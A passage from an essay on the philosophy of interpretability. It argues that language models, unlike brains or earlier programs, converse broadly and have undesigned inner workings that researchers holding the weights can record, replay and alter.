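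Most of his examples are networks that classify images, but the advantages also apply to language models. A model that processes the same text again computes the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware, and a researcher who records its random word choices can replay those too. She can also run two copies from the same point in a conversation, change one activation in one copy, and attribute any difference in the answers to that change. Answering a question changes a person slightly, which is why psychologists need control groups. Smolin and Wilder asked the same model sixteen questions about the same patient, and no answer influenced another.

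Language models are not the first machines to offer this access, though. The chess program and the simulated chip also had complete records, repeatable runs, exact changes and as many copies as anybody wanted. In the 1960s ELIZA could hold a conversation while people examined its workings, though nobody needed beliefs to explain what it said. Surgeons have sometimes placed electrodes in the brains of patients with epilepsy, and in 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported a cell in one such patient that responded to quite different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. These patients can say what they are thinking while researchers record, but the recordings cover only a tiny and arbitrary sample of their neurons.

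A language model also acquires its workings through training. As Olah remarks in the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, people cannot write a program that translates well, but they can train a network that does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a network's weights to a compiled program, the machine instructions left when the readable version is missing, and compares interpreting the network to reverse engineering. The comparison makes the task look slightly easier than it is, because somebody once wrote the readable version of an ordinary program. One of McCarthy's reasons for attributing beliefs was that they are likely to match the structure the designer had in mind, which helps in finding faults. Nobody had in mind a structure for a language model's knowledge of spiders, so an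 attribution to a language model cannot be checked against anyone's intention, except where researchers have deliberately trained something in.

Earlier networks were also open to inspection. Ramsey and colleagues, for example, could list every number in Network A. But that network could only accept or reject short codes, and describing it in terms of beliefs added nothing to a list of its answers.

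People could already inspect the posited states of some earlier systems, and had attributed beliefs to machines while holding a complete record of their parts. But language models are the first systems that converse about almost anything, which makes beliefs and goals a practical way to predict what they do, and that have an inner organisation nobody designed, yet let an investigator record, repeat and alter every step. This claim is about which experiments are possible, and it holds only for people who have the weights. Someone who can only send questions to a company's model is in about the same position as Jones, except that she can ask a fresh copy the same question as often as she likes.
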